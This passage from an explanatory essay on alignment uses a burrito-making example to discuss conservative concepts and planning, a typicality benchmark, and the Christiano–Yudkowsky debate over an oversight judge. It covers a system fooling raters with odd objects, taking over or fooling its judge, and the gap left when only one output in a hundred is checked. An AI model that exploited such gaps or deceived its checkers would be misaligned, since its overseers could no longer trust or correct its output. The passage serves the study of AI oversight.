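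If the system measures toxin content, however, a limit on each trait works very well. Ordinary burritos contain practically no toxins, so the standard deviation is close to zero and even a trace is many standard deviations above average. But this requires knowing which of the many possible contaminants to measure, and conservative concepts were meant to avoid that problem.

### Cooking a burrito the usual way

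One response is to restrict how the system makes a burrito as well as what it makes. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose case for conservatism appears on Arbital, calls this conservative planning. A conservative planner would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them instead of building microscopic machines to assemble a burrito, because cooking is closer to how people usually make burritos. This helps with invisible poison because how a burrito is made is evidence about whether it is toxic. Burritos from ordinary kitchens are rarely toxic, whether or not anyone tests them.

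Yudkowsky's main example is an old proposal to teach an AI system good outcomes by showing it smiling faces. A system that learned the simplest matching concept might fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces, because it could make far more of those than real faces. A conservative concept might require each smile to be on the head of a human being who feels pleasure. A conservative planner might also limit itself to existing ways of making people smile. But heroin is one of these, so Yudkowsky claims only that conservatism gets significantly closer to what the designers intended.

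To plan in this way, a system has to judge which events are ordinary. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Hey, guess what*, using 2,354 situations, each followed by a typical and a less typical event. For example, someone who thanks their boss might mean it or, less typically, might be in tears. They had 330 people in the United States rate how likely the events were, and compared the majority answers with those of 28 model set-ups. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Only GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on scored above .4 for both kinds of event (.43 for the typical ones and .51 for the less typical ones).

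That is a modest result for an OpenAI model from 2026, although some of the disagreement may come from the raters. Each question had only three, and at least two of them called the typical event likely and the other one unlikely in just 36% of the newly written situations. The task is also harder in one respect than spotting an outlandish plan, because both events had to be plausible. A model that misjudges how often people cry in front of their boss might still recognise that restaurants don't assemble burritos with microscopic machines.

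### Yudkowsky's own warning

Yudkowsky hopes that conservatism will prevent several kinds of failure at once. If a system stays near the middle of what people have approved, it won't go to the extreme edge of a concept or into options nobody imagined. But the more designers rely on conservatism, the more harm a single loophole can do. He warns that even a simple and conservative concept might include dangerous instances, and that a powerful enough search for the best instance under some other criterion could find them. Looking for the smallest burrito within the distance limit is an example of such a search.

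Yudkowsky suggests a definition of conservatism under which the system should reject an instance as unusual if it is the only acceptable one with some special property the system is looking for. This would exclude the smallest acceptable burrito. But it may exclude too much, because any burrito the system plans is special in at least one way, which is that the system planned it. He mentions this difficulty but does not resolve it.

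### Most burrito-like or most likely a burrito

In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) questioned whether the system needs a separate notion of conservatism. He proposed that it assign probabilities to many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, not the most burrito-like thing. The sum over hypotheses in Tenenbaum and Griffiths' theory is one way to calculate the probability that something is a burrito.

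Yudkowsky replied that the two might not differ enough. Suppose the approved burritos are fresh and the rejected ones are stale. A system that maximises the probability of approval might remove every trace of staleness, or go further in that direction than any approved burrito.

Whether this happens depends on how the system calculates the probability. Suppose the approved burritos are about two hours old and the rejected ones about 30, and the system fits a smooth curve that gives a burrito aged t hours a probability of

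1 / (1 + exp((t − 16) / 3)).

This is 99.1% at two hours and 99.5% at zero, so the system prefers a burrito fresher than any the user approved. With Tenenbaum's kind of hypotheses, the system discards any rule that excludes an approved burrito. Every approved burrito therefore has a probability of 1, which a new one can equal but not exceed. If some of the remaining rules exclude burritos that are too fresh, a burrito aged zero hours scores lower. Yudkowsky grants that a system may turn out to be conservative if it considers enough hypotheses, but he doesn't think this is obvious.

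His other worry is that the system will learn to predict what people call a burrito and then produce a weird object whose appearance somehow makes them certain that it is one. A mixture of hypotheses gives some protection, because the object would satisfy "people call it a burrito" but not "a tortilla around edible food". The protection disappears if nearly all the probability is on the hypothesis about what people call things, as it is from the start in a system trained only to predict typicality ratings.

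### A judge with fifty times the resources

Three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, the system has to extend the word "burrito" from examples to new cases as its user intends, and he felt hopeless about that. In the second, a burrito is whatever some judging process would accept given enough time, and engineers can run this process. The only remaining danger is that the system makes mistakes, and he argued that designers could leave it to the system to avoid them. If the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a system rewarded for burritos the process accepts can learn the concept and make only definite burritos.

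Yudkowsky thought this replaced an easier problem with a harder one. Generalising cautiously from a few burritos seemed much simpler to him than building an ideal judge, which would have to recognise every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that the system could not take over, or fool with a poison its builders had never heard of.

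Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more powerful than the system that makes the burritos. If it checks 1% of them, it can use 50 times as many resources on each check as the maker uses on a burrito, and the checks raise total resource use by only 50%. He thought this was probably enough but was not sure, and he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

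Checking one burrito in every 100 can teach a system not to cheat if the penalty is large enough, but the other 99 go unchecked. Such checks suit a system in training better than one already making food for people.

Typicality ratings are a poor substitute for Christiano's judge, though they don't settle this disagreement. A rater who spends a few seconds on a photograph and a description has far fewer resources than the system that designed the burrito. If the system learns from old ratings and applies them to new burritos, it is also back in the situation Christiano considered hopeless.

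### Showing the odd ones to a person

Yudkowsky suggests that a system with a typicality limit could flag an unusual instance, or an unusual step in its plan, and ask the user before going ahead, instead of rejecting it outright. Someone who wants a lobster burrito could then have one, and a user with a shellfish allergy could object. Yudkowsky adds that this would have the usual problems of relying on users to check things.

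In the 100-trait example, a distance limit that admits 95% of ordinary burritos flags 50 in every 1,000 although nothing is wrong with them. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of these may stop looking closely. The same limit misses about half of the burritos with a trait 5 standard deviations from the mean. Separate limits on each trait would flag all of those, and the system could tell the reviewer which trait was unusual.

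A poisoned burrito that looks and tastes normal would pass both kinds of limit, and a reviewer who did see it would have no more information than the original raters. Flagging steps in the plan is more promising here because the cause of a hidden danger may be easier to notice than the danger itself. Botulism, for example, sometimes comes from home-canned vegetables. A reviewer who reads "use the home-canned beans" can ask how old they are and how they were canned, but someone looking at a photograph of the finished burrito would have no reason to ask.
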